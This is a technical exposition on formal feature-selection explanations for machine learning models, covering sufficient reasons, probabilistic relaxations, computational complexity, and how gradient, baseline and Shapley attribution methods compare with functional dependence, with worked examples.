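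A collected dataset is also usually only a sample of the support, so an explanation that holds for every input in it can fail on a new one. In another of Cooper and Amgoud's examples, a classifier returns 1 if its first two bits are both 1 or its last two are. In a sample of six inputs, the second bit is 1 whenever the first is. A first bit of 1 therefore appears to guarantee an output of 1, but a single new input could refute this. In their example of an animal classifier, the explanation for a mouse's label is that it feeds its young milk, and the explanation for an eagle's is that it lays eggs. These explanations contradict each other for a platypus, which does both.

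Continuous measurements make this worse. If no two patients in a table have the same cholesterol reading, cholesterol alone determines every patient's output in that table, as does any other column without repeated values. The exact definition then returns single features that explain nothing. It works only when the relation contains enough inputs that match on some features and differ on others, which the designer of a synthetic dataset can arrange.

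### Sufficient reasons in logic-based explanation

Researchers who apply formal logic to machine learning arrived at nearly the same definition. A set of feature values from the input is a sufficient reason for its classification if every way of filling in the remaining features gives the same classification. Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, give the example of a journal that rejects a paper because it has more than 10 pages and a font smaller than 11 points, whatever else is in it. Those two facts are a sufficient reason for the rejection. Other papers call a sufficient reason an abductive explanation or a prime implicant explanation, and Darwiche and Ji (2022), in *On the Computation of Necessary and Sufficient Explanations*, confirm that the three names mean the same thing.

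Unlike the definition of Afchar and colleagues, this one usually covers inputs outside the support. "Every way of filling in the remaining features" normally includes combinations that never occur, such as a pregnant man. A set that is sufficient over all inputs is also sufficient over the support, but a smaller set may be enough over the support alone, as in the three-point XOR. Work on neural networks often also narrows the range by allowing the remaining features to move only a limited distance from their actual values. A set that is sufficient within that distance may not be sufficient beyond it.

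The two literatures also tend to define "minimal" differently. Afchar and colleagues want a set with the fewest features. Most logic-based work requires only a subset-minimal set, from which no feature can be removed, although a different set might be smaller. For Patient 4, blood pressure and age are a subset-minimal set because neither is enough without the other, but smoking alone is a smaller set that is also enough.

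The number of subset-minimal sets can be very large. In one of Cooper and Amgoud's examples, with the number of features set to 11, every feature is yes-or-no and the model returns the eleventh. The data are constrained so that the eleventh feature is "yes" exactly when at least five of the other ten are. For an input with "yes" everywhere, any five of the first ten features fix the output, and all five are needed. That makes 252 subset-minimal sets, plus the eleventh feature by itself. Choosing the smallest set leaves only the eleventh feature. But for Patient 4, choosing the smallest set discards blood pressure and age, and her doctor would probably want to know that she would still be at high risk if she gave up smoking.

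Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026), in *Unifying Formal Explanations*, define a global sufficient reason as a set of features that is sufficient at every input, which is the condition in the global problem above. They say such a set often includes nearly all the features, because a feature can be left out only if it is redundant at every input.

### The cost of finding a smallest set

Hierarchy makes a subset-minimal set fairly easy to find if we can check whether a given set is sufficient. We start with all the features and try to delete each one in turn, removing it if the rest still fix the output. One pass is enough, because a feature that can't be deleted at one stage can't be deleted later, when fewer features remain. The result can depend on the order of deletion. For Patient 4, if we try smoking first, we can delete it, and we end up with blood pressure and age instead of the smaller set.

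On a dataset, the check compares rows. Cooper and Amgoud show that the whole procedure takes at most time proportional to mn², for m rows and n features. For the heart-disease dataset mentioned earlier, with 1,025 records and 13 features, mn² is about 173,000, which is trivial for a computer. The procedure uses only the model's outputs on the rows, so the model can be a black box.

Finding a smallest set is harder. The selected features must distinguish x from every row with a different output, so each such row must differ from x on at least one of them. Choosing the fewest features that meet this condition is the hitting-set problem, which has no known method that is fast in all cases. A program can try all 8,192 subsets of 13 features, but 30 features have more than a billion subsets.

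When the definition covers all inputs instead of a list of rows, the cost depends on the kind of model. Barceló and colleagues worked it out for models with yes-or-no features and two classes:

| Model | Checking a given set | Deciding whether a set of at most k features is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | polynomial time | NP-complete |
| Perceptron (a weighted sum with a threshold) | polynomial time | polynomial time |
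| Multilayer perceptron (a standard neural network) | coNP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |

An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. Computer scientists believe that no such algorithm exists for NP-complete or coNP-complete problems, and that Σ₂ᵖ-complete problems are harder still.

The smallest sufficient set of features is easy to find for a perceptron because each feature adds to the sum independently. We can rank the features by how much changing each one would push the sum towards the other class, and keep as many from the top as we need. In a neural network, features can compensate for one another, so no such ranking exists. We can show that a set is insufficient by finding one combination of values for the other features that changes the prediction, but to show that it is sufficient, we have to rule out every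 such combination. Searching for the smallest set means doing this for many candidate sets.

Finding a smallest set can be much harder than finding a subset-minimal one, even for decision trees, which people usually consider easy to interpret. *On Computing Probabilistic Explanations for Decision Trees* (2022) points out that the deletion procedure quickly finds a subset-minimal set for a tree, but that no polynomial-time algorithm finds a smallest one unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

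Recent work looks for neural networks with enough structure to make the search manageable. A neural additive model passes each feature through its own small network and adds up the results. It is close to a perceptron in that its features can't interact. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (2026) studies the smallest-set problem for these models, and the number of verification queries its method needs grows linearly with the number of features. In each query, a solver tries to prove that a network's output stays within bounds over a range of inputs, which can be slow.

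In *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?*, Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues (2026) asked how much interaction it takes to lose this advantage. They proved that the problem becomes Σ₂ᵖ-hard even if each term in the sum involves at most a fixed number of features. Under standard assumptions, it then requires exponentially many verification queries in the worst case, as it does for unrestricted networks.

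Refaeli and colleagues get back to a linear number of rounds of queries by requiring a condition stronger than sufficiency. Suppose a model adds two terms, both of which depend on a feature we have left out. If the feature is 0, the terms are −2 and 3. If it is 1, they are 3 and −2. The total is 1 either way, so leaving the feature out is harmless. The stronger condition lets the feature be 0 in the first term and 1 in the second, which gives a total of −4 and a different class, so it rejects a set that is sufficient. Any set that passes is sufficient, but it may not be the smallest. In experiments on nine benchmarks, the sets were still much smaller than those from the deletion procedure, and often quicker to find. Such sets are useful for explaining a model, but they aren't safe as an answer key, because a method that found a smaller correct set would get a lower score. Refaeli and colleagues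 also give an exact method for models in which the interacting groups of features are sparse and overlap little.

Another way to save time is to explain a smaller network instead of the original. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) builds a reduced network that returns a range of outputs guaranteed to contain the original's output. If fixing a set of features keeps the whole range within one class, it keeps the original's output in that class too. Again, the guarantee covers only sufficiency, so a set that is minimal for the reduced network may include features the original doesn't need.

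A tester can avoid most of these difficulties by using synthetic datasets with few features and few possible inputs. The designer can often work out the smallest sets while constructing the data.

### What the definition leaves out

A selected set does not show whether a feature raised or lowered the output. Smoking is in the selected set for Patient 1, whose risk is high because she smokes, and in both of Patient 3's sets, although not smoking helps keep his risk low. A reader who wants to know the direction of a feature's effect also needs a score.

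The definition also doesn't measure how much each selected feature matters. Some researchers have tried to derive importance scores from sufficient reasons. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026) review these efforts in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* and present them as a rigorous alternative to SHAP. One proposal, in *On Formal Feature Attribution and Its Approximation* (2023), scores a feature by the proportion of subset-minimal explanations that contain it. Patient 4 has two such explanations, smoking alone and blood pressure together with age, so all three features score 0.5. This seems to understate the importance of smoking, since it is sufficient by itself and the other two are not. The paper also proposes a weighted version.

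The definition also leaves out the form of the relationship. Afchar and colleagues acknowledge that it can't distinguish x₁ + x₂ from x₁x₂ when the inputs are uniformly distributed. In both cases, the output still varies with one feature when the other is known, so the answer is {1, 2}. The only exceptions are inputs to the product where a feature is zero, which have probability zero when the features are continuous. Yet each feature's effect depends entirely on the other's value in the product and not at all in the sum.

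Methods that split a function into separate effects and interactions capture this difference, but they don't replace selection. The functional ANOVA, for example, splits AND into an average of ¼, a term for each bit and a term for their interaction. With all four inputs equally likely, each of the three terms is either ¼ or −¼ at every input. The interaction term has the same magnitude at (1, 0), where one bit determines the output, as at (1, 1), where both are needed. Afchar and colleagues suggest that the two approaches complement each other.

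In practice, small effects cause the most trouble for the exact definition. If a model returns x₁ + 0.001x₂, the definition requires both features at every input, just as it does for x₁ + x₂. Bassan and colleagues report that exact sufficient reasons are often criticized as too rigid, because a condition that allows no exceptions can produce sets too large to be informative. A network with a continuous output usually responds at least slightly to every feature, so the smallest set that fixes its output exactly may be the entire input.

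## Relaxing the definition for noise and small effects

Noisy labels are a bigger problem for the exact definition than small effects. If 1% of the labels in the heart-risk table are wrong, every combination of answers will appear with both labels in a large enough table. Even the full set of features then doesn't determine the label for any patient, so no correct selection exists.

Afchar and colleagues therefore replace the yes-or-no condition with a score and a tolerance η. They start from a probability distribution over inputs X and labels Y instead of a list of examples, so rare inputs get little weight. For each set of features I, a score attr_I(x) measures how nearly x_I, the values of x on I, determines the output. A set passes if its score reaches a threshold that depends on η, and the selection is a smallest set that passes. They give three examples of such scores.

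### Three scores and their thresholds

For a continuous output, the score comes from the conditional variance, which is the spread of the outputs among inputs that match x on I:

g_I(x) = Var(Y | X_I = x_I)

The variance is zero when all those outputs are equal. People usually expect a higher score to mean stronger dependence, so Afchar and colleagues use the inverse, attr_I(x) = 1 / g_I(x). A set passes if attr_I(x) ≥ 1/η, or equivalently, if g_I(x) ≤ η.

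For an output with n possible labels, they use the highest class probability:

attr_I(x) = max_c P(Y = c | X_I = x_I)

This is the share of the most common label among the inputs that match x on I. It ranges from 1/n, when all labels are equally common, to 1, when only one occurs. A set passes if the score is at least 1 − η. The tolerance η is therefore the highest error rate we would accept from always guessing the most common label given only the features in I. In the heart-risk example, with all eight combinations equally common, three quarters of non-smokers are at low risk. With η = 0.25, smoking status alone is enough for Patient 3, who needs two features under the exact definition.

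The third score, normalised entropy, uses the probabilities of all the labels. If P_c is the probability of label c given x_I, then

attr_I(x) = 1 + (Σ_c P_c ln P_c) / ln n

This also equals 1 when only one label occurs, but it falls to 0 when all labels are equally common. Suppose three labels have probabilities of 0.6, 0.4 and 0 for one input, and 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 for another. The highest class probability is 0.6 for both inputs, but the entropy score is 0.39 for the first and 0.14 for the second. With two labels, the two scores always rank sets in the same order, but they need different thresholds, because a highest class probability of 0.95 corresponds to an entropy score of 0.71.

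With η = 0, all three scores lead back to the exact definition, apart from events of probability zero.

### How much a tolerance forgives

Afchar and colleagues illustrate the variance score with two independent features, each uniform between −1 and 1, and the output Y = X₁ + aX₂, where a is between −1 and 1. Once we fix X₁, all the remaining variation comes from aX₂, which has a mean of zero. Its variance is

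Var(Y | X₁ = x₁) = ½ ∫₋₁¹ (at)² dt = a²/3

We can therefore leave out X₂ if a²/3 ≤ η, or |a| ≤ √(3η). With a tolerance of 0.01, |a| can be at most about 0.17. The selection is then {1} at every input, because fixing X₂ alone would leave a variance of 1/3. For larger |a|, we need both features. In the earlier example of x₁ + 0.001x₂, leaving out the second feature leaves a variance of about 0.0000003, so we could leave it out under almost any tolerance.

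Noise in the output also counts towards the tolerance. If we add independent noise with variance σ² to Y, fixing X₁ leaves a variance of a²/3 + σ². With σ² = 0.009 and the same tolerance of 0.01, we can leave out X₂ only if |a| is at most about 0.055. If σ² is above 0.01, fixing every feature still leaves too much variance, so no set of features qualifies. Testers can avoid this by explaining a deterministic model's output, because the tolerance then has to cover only small effects.

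A sensible variance threshold η also depends on the units of the output. If Y is a length in metres, a threshold of 0.01 allows a standard deviation of 10 centimetres. If Y is in centimetres, the same threshold allows only 1 millimetre. No single value of η is sensible for every output, and Afchar and colleagues tune it separately for each method in their experiment.

All of these scores are still unreliable on sparse tables if we calculate them by counting rows. For example, a cholesterol reading that only one patient has gives a variance of zero and a highest class probability of 1. In *Discovering Reliable Approximate Functional Dependencies*, Mandros, Boley and Vreeken (2017) develop an information-theoretic score that corrects for this kind of bias in small or high-dimensional samples. Afchar and colleagues don't need such a correction in their tests, because they know the distribution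 of their synthetic data.

### A rare case that passes for the wrong reason

The following example is made up and doesn't come from Afchar and colleagues. A shop refunds every return except electrical items without a receipt. One return in ten is electrical (X₁ = 1), and half of all customers have a receipt (X₂ = 1), whatever they are returning. The label Y is 1 for a refund and 0 for a refusal, so Y = X₂ if X₁ = 1, and Y = 1 otherwise.

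A customer returns an electrical item without a receipt, and the shop refuses a refund. Her input is (1, 0). The exact definition selects both features, because either a different item or a receipt would have changed the outcome.

| Features fixed at her values | Share refunded | Share refused | Highest class probability | Variance | Entropy score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.0475 | 0.71 |
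| item type | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| receipt | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.53 |
| item type and receipt | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

If we use the highest class probability as the score, with a tolerance of 0.05, we select the empty set, because we can predict the outcome of a return with 95% accuracy without knowing anything about it. That prediction is a refund, but this customer didn't get one. The score takes the maximum over all labels, so it can be high even when the most common label isn't the one we want to explain.

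The example also breaks the hierarchy property, that a larger set should pass whenever a smaller one does. Adding the item type to the empty set lowers the highest class probability from 0.95 to 0.5 and worsens the other two scores. Learning that the item is electrical moves us from a large group where nearly all outcomes are the same to a small group where they are mixed.

Complementary dependence still holds, because each score depends on x only through x_I. If a set passes for one input, it passes for every input with the same values on that set. In the shop example, the empty set passes for the refused customer because it passes for everyone else.

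Such a failure can occur without rare inputs. In the heart-risk example, Patient 2 is a non-smoker at high risk. With η = 0.25, smoking alone still passes for this patient, because three quarters of non-smokers are at low risk. Afchar and colleagues' score is appropriate for finding out whether a few features allow a confident prediction, but it can be badly wrong as an explanation of the model's actual prediction.

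### Fixing the label

We can avoid this error by asking how often the matching inputs have the same label as x, instead of how often they have their own most common label. Wäldchen, Macdonald and colleagues (2019), in *The Computational Complexity of Understanding Network Decisions*, call a set S δ-relevant for a model f and an input x if

P(f(Z) = f(x) | Z_S = x_S) ≥ δ

where Z is a random input. They give each yes-or-no feature an independent, fair chance of being 0 or 1, but the same formula works with other distributions. For the refused customer, the relevant numbers are in the "share refused" column. The empty set scores 0.05 and the item type scores 0.5, so any δ above 0.5 requires both features.

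Researchers in logic-based explanation call such a set a probabilistic sufficient reason, or a δ-sufficient reason. When δ = 1, it is an ordinary sufficient reason. *Probabilistic Linear Explanations* (Koriche, Lagniez and Tran, 2026) gives the example of a successful loan applicant. An exact explanation might have to list six facts, including citizenship and the age of the applicant's account. Income and debt ratio alone might be enough if we accept that 2% of applicants who match on those two facts will be turned down.

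Anchors (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) use the same idea for black-box models. An anchor is a rule about some of the input's features. Its precision, which the algorithm estimates by sampling, is the share of inputs satisfying the rule that get the same prediction as the original input. In a user study, people who saw anchors predicted a model's behaviour on new inputs with less effort and higher precision than people who saw linear explanations or none. Koriche and colleagues object that anchors are not guaranteed to be short. The algorithm can keep adding conditions until the precision is high enough, and a rule that lists every feature has a precision of 1.

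We can also infer less about other inputs from an anchor with precision below 1 than it may appear. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) proves this for decision trees of unlimited size. Whatever labels we choose for a finite random sample of other inputs, some tree fits them all while the anchor keeps its precision. The tree makes its exceptions in tiny regions around the sampled inputs. An exact sufficient reason rules this out, because every input that satisfies it must have the same label.

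For a continuous output, the corresponding change is to measure the spread around the explained value f(x) instead of around the group's average. The two are related by

E[(Y − f(x))² | x_I] = Var(Y | x_I) + (E[Y | x_I] − f(x))²

For the refused customer and the empty set, the variance is only 0.0475, but the average squared distance from her label is 0.95. Koriche and colleagues build on a version of this distance. Their explanation is a short weighted sum of features whose value at x must equal f(x), and they compare x with inputs that have the same weighted sum. The weights show the direction of each feature's effect, which a selected set can't show. In their example of a loan with an 8% interest rate, a low debt ratio contributes −3 percentage points and a short credit history contributes +11. In their experiments, LIME didn't reproduce the model's output at x exactly, and it had a higher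 average squared distance than their methods.

Fixing the label doesn't restore hierarchy. Three quarters of people with high blood pressure share Patient 2's high-risk label, but only half of those who also don't smoke share it. Not smoking counts against high risk, so fixing it as well makes her label less likely.

Complementary dependence also fails, at least between inputs with different labels. The empty set scores 0.95 for a customer who got a refund and 0.05 for one who didn't, even though all customers match on the empty set. A tester who uses this property to check a method's selections would have to compare only inputs with the same label.

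Noise limits the fixed-label score, whichever features are chosen. *On the Limits of Sufficient Explanations* (2026) derives an upper bound from the inputs that match x completely. If they make up 20% of all inputs, and 10% of them have a different label from x, then no explanation can score above 0.98, because every set of features leaves those contradictory cases in the group.

### Finding a small set without hierarchy

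The deletion procedure for finding a subset-minimal set depends on hierarchy. *On Computing Probabilistic Explanations for Decision Trees* gives an example in which the procedure fails. A model with three yes-or-no features returns 0 when exactly two of them are 1, and 1 otherwise. For the input (1, 1, 1) and a threshold of 5/8, the full set passes with a score of 1. Removing any one feature lowers the score to 1/2, so the procedure stops at the full set. But the empty set also passes, because five of the eight possible inputs have the output 1.

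*Locally-Minimal Probabilistic Explanations* (2023) therefore distinguishes between passing sets that fail if we remove any single feature and passing sets that contain no smaller passing set. The first kind is easier to find. For decision trees, finding the second kind is NP-hard, even though the exact version of the problem is easy.

Bassan and colleagues prove that hierarchy holds again if we average the fixed-label score over all inputs. In the shop, fixing the item type raises the average from 0.905, with no features fixed, to 0.95. Knowing the item type makes refunds on electrical items less predictable, but it makes refunds on everything else certain. Because hierarchy holds, a deletion procedure based on the average finds a subset-minimal global set. On a fixed dataset, it runs in polynomial time for any model whose outputs we can compute quickly. But the score for a single customer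 can still fall. For someone who got a refund on an electrical item, fixing the item type lowers the score from 0.95 to 0.5.

For neural networks, Wäldchen and colleagues show that deciding whether a δ-relevant set of at most k features exists is NPᴾᴾ-complete when δ is at least ½ and less than 1. The problem involves searching through possible sets and, to check each one exactly, counting how many of its possible completions have the right label.

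Sampling makes the counting manageable. *Probabilistic Explanations for Linear Models* (Subercaseaux, Arenas and Meel, 2025) uses an inequality for this purpose, which implies that about 18,400 random completions are enough to estimate a score to within 0.01 with 95% confidence, regardless of the number of features. But Wäldchen and colleagues prove that the search remains hard even if we tolerate small errors in the score. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a set within a factor of d^(1−α) of the smallest size, where d is the number of features and α is any positive number. Returning all d features already achieves a factor of d when the smallest set isn't empty, so no such algorithm can guarantee much better than keeping every feature.

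These are worst-case results, and small problems or simple models can be much easier. In *On Computing Probabilistic Abductive Explanations*, Izza, Huang and colleagues (2022) report that δ-relevant sets are easy to compute in practice for decision trees, naive Bayes classifiers and several other families. *Efficient Explanations With Relevant Sets* (2021) uses a looser definition for decision trees, under which it finds subset-minimal sets in polynomial time.

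Subercaseaux and colleagues show a stronger guarantee for linear models. Their method selects features in the same order as the exact method for perceptrons, and it is efficient if the user accepts a threshold close to the requested one, such as 94.9997% instead of 95%. They also show that a small tolerance can greatly reduce the number of features needed. In one example, a model has 1,000 binary features. The first has a weight of 1,000, the others have a weight of 1 each, and the model returns 1 if the total is at least 1,250. For an input of all ones, an exact sufficient reason needs 251 features, but the first feature alone has a score of at least 0.999999.

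That comparison depends on the distribution of the other 999 features. Subercaseaux and colleagues assume that each equals 1 with probability 1/2, so about 500 of them do, twice as many as the model needs. If the probability were 1/5, about 200 would equal 1, and the first feature alone would almost never be enough. The exact sufficient reason would still have 251 features. A probabilistic answer key therefore has to include the distribution as well as the tolerance.

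### Earlier versions in database research

Database researchers have worked on similar relaxations for decades. Armstrong (1974) studied exact functional dependencies, and Kivinen and Mannila (1995) studied approximate ones, which allow some exceptions. A common measure of the exceptions, g₃, is the smallest share of rows we would have to delete to make the dependency exact.

For a single output column, g₃ is closely related to the highest class probability. Within each group of rows that match on I, we keep those with the most common label and delete the rest. The share we delete, g₃, is 1 minus the average of Afchar and colleagues' score over all rows. They describe their score as "strikingly similar" to Kivinen and Mannila's work. In the shop, deleting the 5% of returns that were refused leaves only refunded returns, so even the empty set determines the outcome. A database designer may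 be happy to treat the deleted rows as errors, but a refused customer wants those rows explained.

Allowing exceptions can make it harder to work out which dependencies follow from others. In *Approximate Functional Dependencies*, Fröhlich, Häggblom and colleagues (2026) found a valid consequence that can't be derived with an earlier set of inference rules. Other relaxed dependencies count nearby values as equal, much as the variance score allows for small differences in a continuous output. *Functional Dependencies with Predicates* (2023) combines this approach with g₃, replacing equality with more general comparisons between values.

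Afchar and colleagues write that, to their knowledge, database researchers hadn't studied dependencies "in an instance-wise manner". Conditional functional dependencies are a partial exception, because they hold only for rows that match a given pattern. For example, a postcode may determine the street in one country but not in another. A pattern can also specify exact values on both sides, such as "if the item is electrical and there is no receipt, the shop refuses a refund". If the right-hand side is the label, such a rule means that every row with the given values has the given output, which is also the condition for membership of a functionality domain.

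The idea appeared in database research more than a decade before Afchar and colleagues used it. *Measuring Approximate Functional Dependencies* (2023) cites a 2007 paper on using conditional dependencies for data cleaning and a 2009 paper on estimating their confidence. But data cleaning requires a collection of rules that expose errors in a table, whereas Afchar and colleagues look for a smallest set of features for each input, a problem called instance-wise selection.

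## How gradient, baseline and Shapley methods compare with the definition

To tell whether a set of features I fixes the output at x, we must check every input that matches x on I. Most attribution methods compute something that is easier to compute. Afchar and colleagues treat gradients and comparisons with a baseline as proxies for functional dependence, and derive how each proxy relates to it. The relations below assume a deterministic model f and, unless stated otherwise, no tolerance.

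### Gradients

A gradient method scores feature j by the slope ∂f/∂xⱼ at x. If I fixes the output at x, changing the features outside I has no effect, so their slopes are zero:

x ∈ A_I ⟹ ∂f/∂xⱼ = 0 for every j outside I

This assumes that small changes to those features lead to inputs that can occur.

Under the same assumption, a non-zero slope is strong evidence that feature j is indispensable, meaning that it belongs to every correct answer, because the output changes when only xⱼ changes.

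A zero slope is much weaker evidence, because the function may be flat near x and change further away. Suppose a fan runs at speed max(0, t − 60), where the temperature t ranges from 0 to 100 degrees. At 40 degrees the slope is zero, so a gradient method selects nothing. But the fan would run at speed 40 if the temperature were 100, so we can't know the output without knowing the temperature. The same happens with f = x₁x₂ at (0, 0), where both slopes are zero although we need to know one of the features to know the output.

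If the definition requires exact outputs, gradients can miss features but don't add unnecessary ones. If it tolerates small effects, they can also add unnecessary ones. Take f = x₁ + 0.01 sin(1000x₂), with both features uniform between −1 and 1. The x₂ term stays between −0.01 and 0.01, so leaving x₂ out leaves a variance of only about 0.00005. Yet the slope in x₂ can be as high as 10, while the slope in x₁ is always 1.

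Gradient attributions can also include unnecessary features when small changes move an input outside the support. For the duplicate columns discussed earlier, the model ½x₁ + ½x₂ has a slope of ½ for each column, so both are included. Either column alone determines the output, because the two never differ on the support.

Afchar and colleagues trace the gradient approach to Friedman and Popescu's (2008) test for interactions, which squares the mixed derivative ∂²f/∂x₁∂x₂ and averages it over all inputs. If the average is positive, the effect of one feature depends on the other. Afchar and colleagues consider the test sound for a whole dataset, but not when a method skips the averaging and uses the derivative at a single input. For x₁x₂, the mixed derivative is 1 everywhere, including at (0, 1), where the first feature alone determines the output.

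### Baselines

Baseline methods compare f(x) with an output considered neutral, often the average output among inputs that match x on I. If I fixes the output, all of those inputs have the same output, so it equals their average:

x ∈ A_I ⟹ f(x) = E[f(X) | X_I = x_I]

If the two sides differ, I is not enough to fix the output, and it may not be enough even if they are equal, because higher and lower outputs can cancel in the average. For example, let f = x₁ + x₂, where each feature is independently −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability. At (0, 0) the output is 0, and so is the average over all inputs. The two sides are therefore equal for the empty set, although outputs range from −2 to 2 and both features are needed to fix the output.

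Cancellation can't happen when f(x) is the highest or lowest possible output. For example, if a model returns only 0 or 1 and f(x) = 1, the average output can equal 1 only if the probability of a 0 is zero. The comparison is therefore exact for yes-or-no outputs, but not for probabilities or measurements.

Both proxies give what Afchar and colleagues call "upper bounds for functionality domains". Every set of features that fixes the output passes both proxies, but each may also pass some sets that don't. The smallest set that passes a proxy may therefore be smaller than the smallest set that fixes the output, but never larger.

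Attribution methods rarely test whole sets of features. They usually reduce many comparisons to one score per feature, which can include features that don't belong as well as miss ones that do. For example, the function f = x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂, with both features between 0 and 1, equals 1 whenever x₁ = 1, so {1} is the only smallest set for the input (1, 0.5). Integrated Gradients with a baseline of (0, 0) gives 0.75 to the first feature and 0.25 to the second, because x₂ affects the output along the line from the baseline, where x₁ is still below 1.

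Integrated Gradients also gives zero to any feature that equals its baseline value. Patient 3 answered "no" to all three questions, so if the baseline is three "no" answers, all his features score zero, even though it takes two of them to determine the model's output. Sarpong and Commey list other common baselines, including the population average, a random training example and a blurred version of an image. Different features would score zero with each one.

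LIME's attributions depend on how far from x it samples. Suppose we explain AND by flipping each bit of the input with probability q and fitting an ordinary linear model to the results. At (1, 0), the coefficients are q for the first bit and 1 − q for the second. With q = 0.1, they are 0.1 and 0.9, which correctly gives the second bit more weight. With q = 0.5, both coefficients are 0.5 at every input, so the explanation is no longer instance-wise. At (0, 0), sampling narrowly with q = 0.1 gives both bits a coefficient of only 0.1, so LIME nearly misses them, as a gradient would.

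### Functional ANOVA and Shapley values on AND

Functional ANOVA, introduced earlier, splits AND into its average, a main effect for each bit and an interaction. A bit's main effect is how far knowing that bit alone moves the expected output, and the interaction is whatever remains. With all four inputs equally likely, the split is

x₁x₂ = ¼ + ½(x₁ − ½) + ½(x₂ − ½) + (x₁ − ½)(x₂ − ½)

The last term, the interaction, is non-zero even where one bit is enough, because each term has to average to zero over each of its features. A term that was non-zero only at (1, 1) couldn't do that, so the interaction must also be non-zero at other inputs to balance its value there. The rule makes the split unique, but Afchar and colleagues point out that it creates "artifacts" at individual inputs.

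The split is still useful for global questions. Its three terms each have a variance of 1/16, which add up to the total variance of 3/16. This correctly indicates that both features matter for AND as a whole.

If the value of a set of features is the expected output given those features, each bit's Shapley value is its main effect plus half of the interaction.

| Input (x₁, x₂) | Main effects | Interaction | Shapley values | Smallest set |
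|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | −¼, −¼ | ¼ | −⅛, −⅛ | {1} or {2} |
| (1, 0) | ¼, −¼ | −¼ | ⅛, −⅜ | {2} |
| (0, 1) | −¼, ¼ | −¼ | −⅜, ⅛ | {1} |
| (1, 1) | ¼, ¼ | ¼ | ⅜, ⅜ | {1, 2} |

No Shapley value in the table is zero, so we need a threshold to avoid selecting both bits at every input. If we select features whose scores have absolute values above, say, ¼, the selections at the last three inputs are correct.

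No threshold works at (0, 0), because the bits have equal scores and we must either keep both, which is one too many, or drop both. Under the definition, {1} and {2} are separate correct answers, but the Shapley values merge them into one explanation in which the bits split the credit. Afchar and colleagues test only cases with a single smallest set, because most methods handle ties badly.

The heart-risk example has the same problem. For Patient 2, the Shapley values are about −0.21 for smoking and 0.29 each for blood pressure and age. A threshold of 0.25 selects the correct pair for Patient 2 and smoking alone for Patient 1. But Patient 3's values are about −0.46 for smoking and −0.08 each for blood pressure and age. A threshold can therefore select nothing, smoking alone or all three features, but it can't select smoking with just one of the others.

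The link between splitting a function and scoring its features is not peculiar to AND. Gevaert and Saeys (2024), in *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition*, prove that a broad family of methods based on removing features can be described in this way. Each method corresponds to a particular way of splitting the function and a particular rule for combining the parts. How a method removes features determines the terms. For example, if we remove a bit by setting it to 1, AND becomes

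x₁x₂ = 1 − (1 − x₁) − (1 − x₂) + (1 − x₁)(1 − x₂)

At (1, 0), the only non-zero term after the constant belongs to the second bit, as it should. At (1, 1), every term after the constant is zero, although both bits are needed.

### Averaging outputs or averaging inputs

The Shapley values above average the model's output over the possible values of the absent features. The original SHAP paper also introduced a cheaper approximation, which runs the model once with each absent feature set to its average value. For a set I, the two calculations are

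E[f(x_I, X_rest)] and f(x_I, E[X_rest])

Averaging a model's outputs and averaging its inputs lead to the same feature scores for linear models, but can otherwise lead to very different ones. Suppose the model is f(x) = x², and its only feature x is −1 or 1 with equal probability. The output is always 1, so it doesn't depend on the feature. The average output is also 1, so averaging outputs correctly gives the feature a score of 0. The average input is 0, where the model returns 0, so averaging inputs gives the feature a score of 1 based on an input that never occurs. Afchar and colleagues attribute the much lower accuracy of input averaging in their tests to such inputs.

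When we average outputs, we also have to decide where the absent values come from. Marginal methods draw them from the whole dataset, regardless of the values of the features we keep, while conditional methods draw them only from inputs that match on those features. Sarpong and Commey note that the two agree only when the features are independent. Functional dependence corresponds to the conditional version, because it compares x only with matching inputs that can occur.

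A drawback of conditional values is that they give credit to features the model never uses. *Shapley Sets* (Sivill and Flach, 2023) discusses the model f = x₁ + x₃ when x₂ always equals x₃. If x₁ and x₃ are independent fair bits, the conditional Shapley values at (1, 1, 1) are ½, ¼ and ¼. Dropping the unused column x₂ raises the score of x₃ to ½, although the model's calculation is unchanged. Marginal values give x₂ a score of zero, but computing them requires running the model on inputs where x₂ and x₃ differ. Under the definition, {1, 3} and {1, 2} are both correct answers, and the conditional values again combine them, here by splitting the credit between x₂ and x₃.

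Sivill and Flach propose one joint score for features that interact in the model or depend on each other in the data. They also warn against reading equal Shapley values as equal influence. For f = x₁ + 2x₂x₃, with independent features with mean zero, all three features have a Shapley value of 1 at (1, 1, 1). Setting x₁ to zero lowers the output by 1, but setting x₂ or x₃ to zero lowers it by 2. Their method gives x₂ and x₃ a joint score of 2.

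### The dispute over SHAP scores

Joao Marques-Silva and co-authors argue that even exact SHAP scores can mislead. They call a feature relevant to a prediction if it belongs to at least one subset-minimal sufficient reason, and they consider a score misleading if it is zero for a relevant feature or nonzero for an irrelevant one.

*Towards Trustable SHAP Scores* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2025) gives the example of a regression tree with two yes-or-no features. The tree returns 1 if x₁ = 1. If x₁ = 0, it returns −0.5 when x₂ = 0 and 1.5 when x₂ = 1. The output to be explained is the one at (1, 1), and all four inputs are equally likely.

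| Features revealed | Expected output |
|---|---|
| none | 0.75 |
| x₁ | 1 |
| x₂ | 1.25 |
| x₁ and x₂ | 1 |

Revealing x₁ first raises the expected output by 0.25, and revealing it second lowers it by 0.25, so its SHAP score, the average of the two changes, is 0. Revealing x₂ first raises the expected output by 0.5, and revealing it second does nothing, so its score is 0.25. But x₁ alone determines the output, and x₂ is irrelevant. Unlike the AND example, this example has a single correct answer, but no threshold gives it, because any threshold that keeps x₁ also keeps x₂.

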